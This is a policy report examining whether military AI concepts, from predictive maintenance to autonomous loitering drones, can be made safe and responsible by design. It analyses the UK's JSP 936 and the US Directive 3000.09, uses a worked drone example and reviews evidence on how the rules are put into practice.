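# Whether Military AI Applications Can Be Made Safe and Responsible by Design

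## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from forecasting repairs to proposing targets for air strikes. Most defence ministries judge such a system by how its makers build it and how its operators use it. The UK Ministry of Defence takes this position explicitly in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Critics want to rule out some uses however well the systems are engineered. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews reported from the UN weapons talks in Geneva.

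### Six applications

Logistics is at the end of the range furthest from the use of force. The US Air Force has a tool for predictive maintenance called the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA). Software of this type combines sensor readings with repair records to estimate when a part will need attention. Maintenance staff act on the forecast, and the software plays no part in firing weapons.

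A ship's crew has much less time to respond to an incoming anti-ship missile, sometimes only seconds. Guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx therefore have an automatic mode in which radar finds and tracks the missile and the gun opens fire without a separate order for each target. The crew switches this mode on beforehand, then watches the engagement and stops the gun if something looks wrong.

In Ukraine, jamming regularly cuts the radio link between a small drone and its pilot. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones offers a "Last Mile module" which, according to the company, lets the drone complete its attack after losing the link. The drone's classification depends a good deal on how much the pilot decided before then. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups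 that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone that flies on towards the lorry its pilot had marked is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone that loses its link and then looks for any lorry of that type might look identical from the ground, but it is an autonomous weapon, meaning one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

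Target-recommendation software is a kind of decision-support system, a system that proposes targets, plans or assessments and leaves the decision to a person. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes as in use in every US regional command. It grew out of a project that began in 2017, in which engineers built image-recognition models to point out objects of interest to analysts who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a congressional subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. He gave no figure for mistaken strikes or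 for the time an officer spent on each proposal.

AI agents take on more of the planning. An AI agent uses a language model (a model that produces text by predicting what comes next) to carry out several steps towards a goal, with other software as tools. In June 2026 the Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War (DOW), announced Agent Network. Its *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. According to the department, the agents do not select or strike targets on their own, and commanders remain in charge of every decision.

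*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical planning agent that works from a campaign objective supplied by commanders. The agent assigns parts of the problem to three subordinate agents, which handle supplies, strike options and intelligence collection, and merges their answers into courses of action. It revises these options without waiting for an instruction when the enemy moves or the weather changes, and it carries its earlier plans over from one session to the next. People set the objective and choose among the options, but the agent makes many of the decisions in between.

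Nuclear early warning has the highest stakes of any military AI application. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, radars track objects that rise above the horizon, and software turns the signals into a warning. Duty officers assess whether the warning is genuine, and a political leader decides on any response. Machine learning could be used in detection, for instance to distinguish a launch from a large fire, while people would still assess the warning and decide on any response.

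The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out a common shorthand for the human role in these kinds of weapons. A human is "in the loop" when an operator selects the target, "on the loop" when the weapon selects it and an operator can halt the attack, and "out of the loop" when the weapon needs no further intervention. When the ship's gun is in automatic mode, its crew is on the loop. The gun is still an autonomous weapon under the US definition because it can select and engage targets by itself, even though the crew can stop it. The shorthand fits Maven and Agent Network less well because they are not weapons, which also puts them outside the US directive.

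### Why "AI" is too broad a word

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, survey military uses from drone swarms to office email and argue that an objection to one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. They compare two intelligence tools. Clearview AI sells face recognition, where the obvious worries are false matches and bias against people with certain features. Primer sells software that picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, translates it and summarises it. This software doesn't use faces, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious if it has had little exposure to the dialect. They think GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching the Pentagon's own policy documents, raises few concerns because its users mostly retrieve existing text and seldom generate new text.

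The word "AI" also covers both learning and autonomy, which can occur separately. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) quotes a US official as saying that not all autonomous weapons will incorporate AI. Wood and colleagues point out that weapons that select and engage targets by themselves have existed for decades, including the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar transmitters. PANDA is the reverse case, since it analyses data but does not attack anything. Official definitions do little to narrow the term. The Ministry of Defence describes AI as machines performing tasks that normally require human intelligence, "especially when the machines learn from data how to do those tasks", and its examples include both expert systems, which apply stored knowledge, and large language models.

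Even the name of a system can be too coarse a basis for judging its use. Wood and colleagues leave out the context of use for reasons of length, but grant that it usually affects whether a use is permissible more than the system itself does. The same homing module raises different questions when used against a warship on the open sea than when used over a town. The unit of judgement in the rest of this report is therefore the concept, meaning a proposed military use of AI, defined by its task, targets, environment and planned human involvement before anyone builds a particular system.

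### Software that learns from data

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. To recognise an incoming missile, the programmer might specify a minimum speed, a maximum height and a course towards the ship. If a gun using this rule fires at the wrong object, an engineer can read the rule, see which condition was too loose and change it. Military decision-support systems worked in roughly this way from the 1970s. They used decision trees, and developers gradually added more knowledge of the field to them.

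Developers build a machine-learning component differently, starting with a general mathematical model that contains many adjustable values. They feed it examples, such as thousands of images labelled "tank" or "no tank", and an algorithm adjusts the values step by step until the model's answers match the labels well enough. The finished component consists largely of those values. Its behaviour comes from the data, and no line of code contains the rule it uses to tell a tank from a tractor.

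A model is therefore less reliable in situations that its training data doesn't cover. Wood and colleagues give an example from maintenance. When a fault destroys an aircraft, the sensor records may be lost with it, so the surviving records used to train a model include too few of the worst failures. A model can also give right answers for unexpected reasons because, as the Ministry of Defence warns, AI can respond to different features of the data than a person would. If every tank in the training images stood on churned mud, the model may have learned to recognise the mud rather than the tanks.

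Errors are also harder to fix. An engineer usually has to change the data or the training and produce a new version, which may lose an ability the old one had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. For this reason, the Ministry of Defence requires teams to test existing behaviours as well as new ones after each update. It also asks that data be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. "Balanced" can mean that rare objects appear more often in the training data than in the world, so that the model learns them.

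The amount of training data matters less than whether the data cover the conditions in which soldiers will use the weapon. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace equips its Cheongeom anti-tank missile with an algorithm that learned from more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make 3.7 to 9.25 hours of film, and they question whether that is enough for a weapon. But running time is a crude measure, because developers probably choose still images with care.

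### Conditions, checks and confidence

A system's operational design domain is the stated place, weather, targets and interference for which designers built and tested it. Suppose a company develops and tests a drone's homing software using tracked vehicles on open farmland, by day, in summer. A snow-covered wood at dusk and a field of inflatable decoys are both outside that domain, so the summer trials give no direct evidence about how the software would perform in either. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to demonstrate that a system behaves safely when inputs fall outside its domain, and to monitor during operations whether the system is still inside it. When a ministry buys a civilian product, the domain changes, most obviously because an enemy will now try to make the product fail.

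Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification meets the need. Suppose the specification for the homing software requires it to find nine out of ten tanks in a set of test images. If it does, it passes verification. It may still fail validation, for example if both armies drive the same model of tank and the troops need a system that can distinguish enemy tanks from their own.

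Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system before and during its use. Richard and colleagues divide it into a claim, the evidence for the claim, and an argument that connects the two. For the homing software, the claim might be that it will find enemy armour on a certain front in winter, and the evidence might be five hundred flights over a test range. The argument would then be the reasons for treating results from the range as a guide to performance at the front. An argument can also be a comparison. Where software takes over route planning from people, the Ministry of Defence accepts the argument that the risk is no greater than it was with human planners. The decision to put a system into service is separate, and an authority outside the test organisation usually makes it by weighing the evidence against military need, cost and schedule.

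### Three rules of the law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to attacks with or without AI. Three of its rules recur throughout the debate.

Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. If an army lorry and a family car are travelling on the same road, the attacker may target only the lorry.

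Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A lorry carrying army blankets is a lawful target, but bombing it while it stands outside a full school would break this rule. The rule allows some civilian harm, so if the vehicle were a rocket launcher about to fire on a city, the far greater military advantage would make the judgement much harder.

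Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to protect civilians, such as checking the target, choosing the time and weapon with care, and calling off an attack when circumstances change. For example, a commander should not bomb an arms factory at noon if bombing it at night, when the workers are at home, would achieve the same military result.

### Safe and responsible

Official documents often pair "safe" with "responsible," but they are different requirements. In most industries, a safe machine hurts nobody. Weapons are meant to harm, so "safe" has a narrower meaning here: a military system is safe when its use causes no intolerable unintended harm. For weapons, unintended harm is harm to the wrong people or objects, or harm at the wrong time, such as a drone attack an hour after a ceasefire begins. The ordinary meaning still works for logistics software, where a missed crack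 in a wing can kill the crew.

The dispute centers on what the Department of Defense calls an "unintended engagement," in which a weapon strikes people or things that its commanders and operators did not mean to attack. The department lists coding errors, human error, jamming and decoys among the possible causes, so a weapon that works as designed can still be involved in a failure. The department says that reducing failures means lowering unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, and does not mean never firing. Not firing a ship's defensive gun during an attack can also lead to deaths.

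"Responsible" means that a use is lawful, that identifiable people answer for its results, and that the reasons for it justify the harm. The Ministry of Defence addresses the second element in its principle of responsibility, which calls for clearly established human responsibility and defined means of human control throughout a system's life.

A military use of AI can meet the standard for safety without meeting the one for responsibility, or the reverse. Suppose that recommendation software correctly identifies a newspaper editor, an officer approves the strike, and the missile kills only the editor. Everything worked as the officer intended, but the attack was unlawful because the editor was a civilian. A navy may also have careful legal advice, a named officer answerable for each decision and a pressing need, and still install a gun whose radar misidentifies a passing helicopter as a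 missile. The two standards overlap because the American definition of an unintended engagement also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows, so a single strike can be both unsafe and irresponsible.

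## What it means to call a military AI concept unsafe in principle

Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) is the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI. In its November 2024 cover note, the ministry says that a system's compliance with ministry policies and ethical principles depends on how the system does something, not on what it does. Any concept could turn out well or badly depending on choices people make during the system's life, so the ministry says it cannot list which concepts are acceptable. It accepts that a concept might be "fundamentally and intrinsically incapable" of safe, responsible and ethical delivery, but thinks it much more likely that teams could "ultimately" deliver a concept properly, provided they follow the publication's rules.

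The same idea appears in the Ministry of Defence's policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which compares AI with electricity. People planning a large system that will run on electricity start with what they want it to achieve. They don't usually debate whether electricity makes the plan unsafe, and they deal with its dangers through design, manufacture, operation and disposal. The paper favours a similar approach to AI because limits imposed at the start could be arbitrary and would soon be out of date. It concedes, however, that some concepts may prove in practice to have no safe and responsible version.

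### The ministry's argument, premise by premise

Set out as premises, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Whether a system meets the standard depends on how it does its task, not on what the task is.
2. People can change how it does the task, either in the machine or in the crews, procedures and equipment around it.
3. For nearly every concept, some set of changes would bring the system up to the standard.
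4. The ministry's processes lead teams to those changes, or stop the project if there are none.

If all four are true, a ministry risks little by starting work on an idea and gains little from a list of forbidden ones.

Premise 1 is right if it means only that the task alone rarely settles the matter. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, made a similar point to a House of Lords committee, arguing that nobody can judge an autonomous weapon in isolation from the wider system, including the human decisions it informs. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but the point is sound. Taken literally, though, the premise is false. Suppose an army asks for a drone that finds and kills soldiers who have surrendered. Killing them is unlawful, and no sensor, test or supervising officer would change that. The ministry, which promises to obey the law, would therefore refuse the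 drone because of what it does.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the UK and 51 other states acknowledged in a May 2023 joint statement that the law of armed conflict automatically prohibits some weapons. The UK also co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons that by their nature could not be used lawfully.

The refusal to write a list also does not follow from the premise. If teams can deliver any concept badly, nobody can list concepts that are always acceptable. But a list of unacceptable concepts would need only a few that nobody can deliver well, and the ministry grants that some may exist.

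Premise 2, that people can change how a system works, is mostly sound. JSP 936 requires teams to constrain a system's behaviour, and it mentions limits on place, time and function. But some changes can't be made for particular tasks. The 2022 policy paper gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, whose defences may need to open fire faster than a person could react. An officer cannot approve each shot, so the ministry would exercise control beforehand by setting the system's operating limits. There are also things the ministry cannot change at all, such as the design of an enemy's weapons.

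The argument depends mostly on premise 3, the claim that nearly every concept has an acceptable version. "Much more likely" is an estimate, and the cover note gives no cases or figures to support it. The closest thing to a reason is the electricity analogy, which is a good answer to someone who rejects a stock-control program merely because it contains AI, since that person has not identified anything that could go wrong.

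The analogy with electricity is weaker for weapons. Engineers can calculate how much current a cable will carry before it overheats, whereas the 2022 paper lists unpredictability among the main challenges of AI. The software in an autonomous weapon also determines where the gun points, which electricity doesn't do in a motor, so a question about the AI is also a question about the task. And people sometimes reject even electrical devices at the planning stage, as opponents of the electric chair do when they don't think better wiring would answer their objection.

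In the Ministry of Defence's *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026), the head of the UK's armed forces compared doubts about AI's importance with earlier doubts about the internet and cloud computing. His comparison is about usefulness, and people who underestimated how useful the internet would be could still have been right about its dangers.

Premise 4 depends on procedures that are still new. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the department's implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that a new taskforce has £100 million to speed up the adoption of AI, along with exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. Those exemptions do not necessarily cover JSP 936, which requires teams to halt development or use when the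 ethical risks are unacceptable. The premise therefore has some basis, but there is little public evidence yet of how often the ministry stops a project.

### The opposing claim

A military AI concept is unsafe in principle when no system that implements it could meet the required standard of safety and responsibility, however good the engineering. A safe system causes no intolerable unintended harm, so someone has to decide how much unintended harm is tolerable. A more lenient decision could make a concept acceptable without any change to the system.

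Supporters can show that a concept is deliverable with one acceptable system, but critics who call it unsafe in principle have to rule out every possible system, so a single failure does not prove their case. According to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. The deaths are evidence about that drone and how Russia used it, but they don't establish that every autonomous drone would kill civilians.

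### Five grounds for the claim

Critics can call a military AI concept unsafe in principle on at least five grounds. The division is this report's own, not the ministry's or its critics', and is useful because a single phrase can cover more than one ground. For example, Christian Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told the House of Lords committee that a critical issue was whether any system "can or should" incorporate ethical decision-making by AI. Better engineering might change whether a system can do this without changing whether it should.

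The most direct reason to call a concept unsafe in principle is that its task requires something no machine can supply, so no design could meet the standard. The UK already argues this way about one class of weapon. In its 2022 policy paper, the ministry opposed systems that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement, arguing that their use could not satisfy fundamental principles of the law of armed conflict. This report counts planned human involvement as part of a concept, so the UK has in effect ruled out some concepts in advance. The ministry would reply that the human role belongs to the "how", and much of the dispute over "how" and "what" is about which of the two includes that role.

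A design might also meet the standard even if no one can show that it does before it is used. Suppose engineers build an alarm for a kind of attack that has never happened. They can test it only against attacks they have imagined, so an officer who relies on the alarm would be guessing, even if it is excellent. The ministry's JSP 936 requires confidence in a system to match the reliance people place on it, and says that in some applications the difficulty of assurance will present too much risk for AI to be used. Making the alarm more accurate wouldn't remove this difficulty, because the engineers would still need a better way to test it.

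Some critics would object even to a machine that never made a mistake, because they believe only a person should decide to kill another person. Statistics about accuracy do not address this objection. The ministry's 2022 paper contains the main counter-argument, which is that AI may sometimes lead to more ethical outcomes, and that it might then be unethical not to use it. If a drone would kill fewer civilians than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier, its supporters can ask why those civilians should die for the sake of the principle. Trials on a test range cannot settle this moral dispute.

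A concept can also fail because the limits that would make it safe would make it militarily useless. The ministry uses its hypersonic example to argue that real-time supervision is not always necessary. A critic can accept the example but conclude that a weapon has no acceptable version if real-time supervision is the only adequate safeguard and makes the weapon useless. How useful a weapon must be depends on the army, since one that is short of soldiers might still want a weapon that a better-staffed army would consider too restricted.

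Lastly, a system may be safe alone but dangerous once rivals have it. Suppose two neighbouring countries each install software that answers an attack within seconds. Both systems work as their designers intended, but a false alarm in one country sets off a response in the other before anyone can telephone. JSP 936 requires teams to consider effects between interconnected systems, but the ministry cannot fix another country's system. In its 2024 response to the House of Lords, the government argued that adversaries will press for legal limits on others while pursuing unsafe uses themselves. That may be a reason for the UK to keep its options open, but it doesn't make the two systems any safer together. A ministry that examines only its own system could approve it without noticing the problem, so this danger can count as a ground for calling a system unsafe in principle only if the standard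 covers what happens when rivals copy it.

### In principle, or with present techniques

To call a military AI concept unsafe in principle, a critic has to base the objection on something that better engineering would not change. This could be a legal or moral rule, a rival's behaviour, or the fact that information the weapon needs does not exist yet when it has to act. The objection that software cannot reliably tell a fighter from a farmer carrying a spade does not meet this test, because it concerns present techniques and could stop being true within five years.

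Neither a sensor nor a human soldier can detect that a fighter is going to surrender before he has made up his mind. A standard that required this would rule out ordinary infantry along with the machine. A critic who calls a military AI concept unsafe in principle because of missing information therefore has to identify information that a person at the scene could obtain and a machine could not, or explain why the machine should meet a stricter standard.

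The ministry's worry that early limits go out of date is a fair objection to permanent bans based on present techniques. In his June 2026 speech, the head of the armed forces said that, on current trends in cyber work, the length of task AI can complete was doubling every four or five months by a common measure. This does not show that AI is getting better at recognising surrender, but it is a reason to attach a review date to claims about what software cannot do. Whether a system is unsafe in principle or only with present techniques makes no practical difference to a commander who has to decide this month, because a system that nobody can yet build safely should stay out of use either way.

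### A loitering drone over a city

A loitering drone circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it and explodes. Suppose an army wants to use such drones to kill enemy fighters in a city where civilians still live. An operator launches each drone with instructions to target an adult carrying a weapon, and nobody intervenes after that. The drone's camera records a man holding something long. He may be a fighter, but he may also be a plumber carrying a pipe, or a fighter about to surrender.

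The army first adds a geofence, a boundary in the drone's software that the drone must not cross, around the four streets nearest an enemy headquarters. This puts fewer civilians at risk, and the commander can find out more about who is inside. The software still mistakes plumbers for fighters as often as before, and an enemy who falsifies the satellite signals could lead the drone across the boundary. The concept is the same, since the drone still attacks people in an inhabited part of a city. If the army instead drew the fence around a walled barracks that civilians never enter, the danger to them would nearly disappear. But this would be a different concept, because the drone would no longer operate in the environment that caused the problem.

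The next restriction is a twenty-minute time limit, after which the drone disarms itself. This gives the commander's knowledge of the streets less time to go out of date, but each identification is as unreliable as before. Whether the limit defeats the concept's purpose depends on what the army wanted the drone to do. In twenty minutes it could support an assault on the headquarters, but it could not replace a platoon guarding the streets overnight.

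Finally, the army requires the drone to send a picture to an operator and wait for approval before each attack. The operator can now notice the pipe or the raised hands, if the picture is clear and there is time to look. Because an operator now selects each target, the drone would count as semi-autonomous under the US directive. The planned human involvement has changed, so this is a new concept, and evidence that it is safe would not show that the original was. The change also makes the drone less useful to the army, which may have wanted autonomy for streets where jamming cuts the radio link. There, the drone would circle without ever receiving an answer. If the designers let it attack anyway when the link fails, they have brought back the original concept.

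One machine can thus carry out several concepts. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) record a proposal that suppliers build in a "dial" for human involvement, so that users could set the limits themselves. The panel also heard that some legal requirements cannot change, which implies that some settings should not be on the dial at all. Assessing the drone at its most cautious setting would reveal little about the others, so JSP 936 requires teams to analyse the effects on people at every level of autonomy.

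### When a redesign is a new concept

A simple rule drawn from the drone example is that a redesign is a new concept if it changes the task, the targets, the environment or the planned human involvement. The rule is clear when applied to human confirmation but works poorly for the geofence, because an army can shrink the fence street by street, from a whole district to an empty yard, without any single step plainly changing the environment.

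In such cases, it helps to ask whether the commander who requested the original drone would accept the redesigned one as what she asked for. If she wanted a guard for the night, she would not accept the twenty-minute limit. But an official can describe the purpose so broadly that almost anything achieves it. For example, if the purpose is to defeat infantry in cities, a rifle achieves it. Both tests work better if someone writes down the concept, including the least it must achieve, before the redesign begins.

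The ministry's cover note has no such requirement. In it, the ministry expects that, whatever the concept, teams could ultimately modify the system or its surroundings to achieve meaningful human control. If the concept counts as the same one after any modification, nothing could prove this claim false. The autonomous drone could become a flying camera with a soldier deciding each shot, and the ministry could still record a success. "Ultimately" also sets no deadline, so officials could describe any failed project as one that has not succeeded yet. The claim applies only where teams follow the rules, so officials can also attribute a bad result to a team's failure to follow them.

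Others have asked the Ministry of Defence to be more definite. Its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2022) record the view that rules or guidance on red lines were needed, and an understanding of what operators could trade off. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the ministry to consider in what circumstances it would decide that the risks of using AI outweigh the benefits. Outsiders cannot easily check the ministry's thresholds. The second part of JSP 936 contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, but *Supporting Resources*, a web page for defence project teams, lists it as unavailable to the public.

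The ministry can reasonably reply that its claim is a working policy for deciding where to begin, and that a policy can be sensible without being a testable prediction. It also has reason to distrust lists. In its 2024 response, the government refused to adopt the House of Lords committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, partly because a ban based on it could cover systems whose controls prevent any autonomous behaviour in practice. It also feared that an official definition would become the starting point for a treaty banning some systems. Critics can make their own claim just as impossible to refute if they respond to every autonomous weapon that seems acceptable, such as a ship's defensive gun, by saying it isn't the kind they meant.

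Before work begins, both sides would have to agree on a description of the concept, the minimum military effect it must have, the standard it must meet and a date for the verdict. If the ministry then published the concepts it had abandoned, others could check its "much more likely" estimate. The city drone, for example, might be described as one that attacks enemy fighters in an inhabited district for at least six hours, with nobody approving each attack. The version with human confirmation and the one that disarms after twenty minutes would then no longer count as successes, but the version with only a geofence still could.

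British policy does not clearly settle that last case. The ministry insists on context-appropriate human involvement, but it also accepts that people can exercise control by setting a system's operational parameters, such as a geofence. In 2024, however, it said that a fight at sea might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that UK defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. That would make the geofenced drone easier to approve, but it would not make the drone's software any better at distinguishing civilians from fighters.

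## Principles, reviews and approvals for responsible delivery

The Ministry of Defence thinks teams could deliver almost any concept properly if they follow its rules, so it matters what those rules require. Suppose the British Army wants a small unarmed drone that flies ahead of its guns and recognises vehicles. Its onboard software labels each vehicle as enemy armour, an army lorry or a civilian vehicle, then sends the labelled picture to an artillery officer, who decides whether to fire. JSP 936 covers this drone because the Ministry's examples of AI within scope include software that detects and identifies objects for reconnaissance.

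### The drone under the British rules

The rules apply from the moment anyone sees a possible use for AI until the Army disposes of the drone. They use "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. The team must begin with an ethical risk assessment, in which it identifies everyone the drone could affect, including the people the guns will target, and considers whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The team then combines the likelihood and severity of the harms into one rating, and repeats the assessment if the project's scope changes materially.

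The risk rating determines who must approve the project. The Army can approve projects with minor or moderate risk itself. Projects with major risk go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Those with critical risk go to the ministry's Second Permanent Under Secretary, a senior civil servant, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

The ministry bases the level of approval on residual risk, the risk that remains if every control works as intended. If the drone team assumes that the artillery officer will catch most mistaken labels, it can rate the remaining risk as moderate and keep the decision within the Army. But if officers under fire accept nearly every label, the real risk is higher, and the people who review major risks may never have seen the project. The ministry has a sensible reason to count controls, since ignoring them would send almost every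 weapon to its most senior officials for approval. A team could reduce the problem by also rating the risk without the officer's check, to see how much the rating depends on that check.

Each of the Ministry of Defence's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The Army's officer has to ensure that all of the Army's AI projects have proper assurance in place, and that teams identify and manage the risk when they trade ethical concerns against military effectiveness. According to the ministry's 2025 report on these officers, they do not test or certify systems and are not responsible for the assurance of individual systems. Under JSP 936, a project's risk owners judge whether the assurance evidence is good enough. The ministry recommends an ethics manager and an independent ethics check for large or ethically risky projects, but it does not require either.

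Engineers must also carry out a hazard analysis to identify dangers that the AI itself introduces. For the drone, these might include a tarpaulin that makes a lorry look like a tank, or training data that contain no ambulances. The team reports each new hazard to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system, including the guns. A learned model has no line of code that an engineer could check against a requirement such as "never label an ambulance as armour", so the team must show that the learning algorithm and the data requirements together meet the requirement's intent. This evidence is weaker because it depends on how well the chosen examples represent what the drone will see.

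The data rules are designed to stop a team from assessing its own work. The team must keep three separate sets of images: one to train the model, one that developers use to check whether it has learned enough, and one that a separate team uses to verify the result. If a single flight over a column of lorries supplied images for all three, the verifiers would be testing the model on scenes almost identical to those it learned from. The team must also record where its data came from, partly because an enemy could plant misleading images. The ministry recommends training the model on images from sensors with the same characteristics as those on the finished drone.

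Once the drone is in service, the Army must monitor its performance and withdraw it for review if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. Monitoring is difficult for a system that directs artillery. If a shell destroys a vehicle ten kilometres behind the front, nobody may be able to inspect the wreck, and the Army's records may only repeat the software's identification of it as an armoured vehicle. Flights over vehicles whose identity the Army already knows would help, but they would not reproduce an enemy's efforts to deceive the drone.

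### The rule against adopting AI

Paragraph 206 of JSP 936 deals with systems that a team cannot adequately check. The Ministry of Defence calls the risk that comes from the assurance process itself "assurance risk". It lists causes including imprecise requirements, excessive complexity and behaviour that is unpredictable or changes over time. The ministry says these problems will present too much risk in some applications, and that AI "must not be adopted" in those cases.

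This is the closest the directive comes to the critics' position, but the paragraph sets no threshold and does not say who should apply it. The obvious candidates are the project's risk owners, who judge the evidence, and whoever must approve projects with that risk rating. All of them are inside the ministry, and some may also be responsible for delivering the equipment. Lawyers and outside ethicists can advise against a project, but the paragraph gives them no power to stop it.

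The ministry recognises that some AI applications cannot comply with every requirement, and it lets teams tailor the rules if they assess and manage the additional risk. If the drone team cannot show how its software performs in snow, it could cite paragraph 206 and give up the software, or it could tailor the requirement and continue, recording snow as a risk. The published directive contains no test for choosing between the two.

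In its 2025 report, the Ministry of Defence named no application that it had refused under this rule. This is weak evidence against the rule, because JSP 936 was less than a year old and teams may drop poor ideas before anyone formally refuses them. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the rule is working or nobody uses it. The ministry could help by publishing the number and general type of projects it has refused, without revealing anything about a particular weapon.

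### The American directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, covers less ground but specifies more clearly who decides. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

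Several kinds of weapon go through the ordinary approval process without senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised weapons that defend a base, a crewed ship or a deployed drone against incoming objects. The exemption for defensive weapons covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, so a gun that automatically fired at people approaching a base would need senior review. The department also exempts autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which could include some jammers.

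Under these rules, small design changes determine how the vehicle drone is treated. The directive does not cover the unarmed version. If the Army added a warhead and let an operator choose each vehicle, the drone would have to meet the directive's design and testing standards but would not need senior approval. If the software chose the vehicles, the drone would need senior approval at both points. The British rules cover all three versions, which is an advantage because a family in a wrongly labelled car is in the same danger whether the explosive arrives on the drone or in a shell.

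The American rules are better at catching a redesign that amounts to a new concept. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that the officials reviewed. So does a non-autonomous weapon that engineers make autonomous. If the three officials had approved the drone for attacking armour on open farmland, the Army could not send it into a city without new approval. People can argue about what counts as a substantial difference, but the directive at least requires them to decide before the new version is developed or fielded.

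The department also requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or request further input from an operator. But like the British ministry, the department does not list uses that are always unacceptable. It tells the armed services to consider only weapons that are technically feasible, lawful and consistent with the directive, and leaves reviewers to apply those conditions case by case.

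### Evidence from the first years

When the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, it said the document was in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were unfinished. Teams that could not yet meet a requirement were to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The ministry had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles, so the Army would have had no standard description of what the drone's data verifiers needed to know.

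A year later, seventeen defence organisations had a responsible officer, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. In their statements, the officers also reported a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people, which the Ministry of Defence called the most significant challenge they had identified. Some organisations lacked the expertise to judge what suppliers were offering them. The ministry nevertheless concluded that governance matched the level of AI activity. That may have been true in 2025, when a minority of the organisations were not yet using AI, but the match will be harder to maintain as more of them adopt it.

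These findings come from the ministry's assessment of its own work and mostly describe the arrangements it has put in place. The ministry did not say how many projects had gone through an ethical risk assessment or how many had changed as a result. The findings show that the ministry has appointed people to run the process, but without these figures readers cannot tell whether the process has made drones less likely to make errors such as mislabeling a car.

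The ministry also has an ethics advisory panel, whose members include academics, people from industry and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), the panel met that December for the first time since February, and the ministry had not yet confirmed the panel's future chair. Members asked to meet more often. The panel advises on policy and cannot approve or refuse projects. More meetings would improve its advice, but there would still be no independent body to enforce paragraph 206.

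At the same meeting, panel members warned that looking at isolated examples of decision-support software hides its gradual effect on the people who use it, and that tools used long before a targeting decision can strongly influence it. A project-by-project process could easily miss these effects. The vehicle drone might feed a map, a second program might rank the vehicles on it, and a third might propose which gun to use. Each could receive a moderate rating, even though the officer at the end relies on all three. JSP 936 does ask teams to understand how AI behaves alongside other systems, but members suggested that future doctrine might also look at how to track the smaller actions that AI has informed and the checks people made on them.

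More direct evidence of practice comes from the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public spending for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story carried by an Arizona radio station, reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

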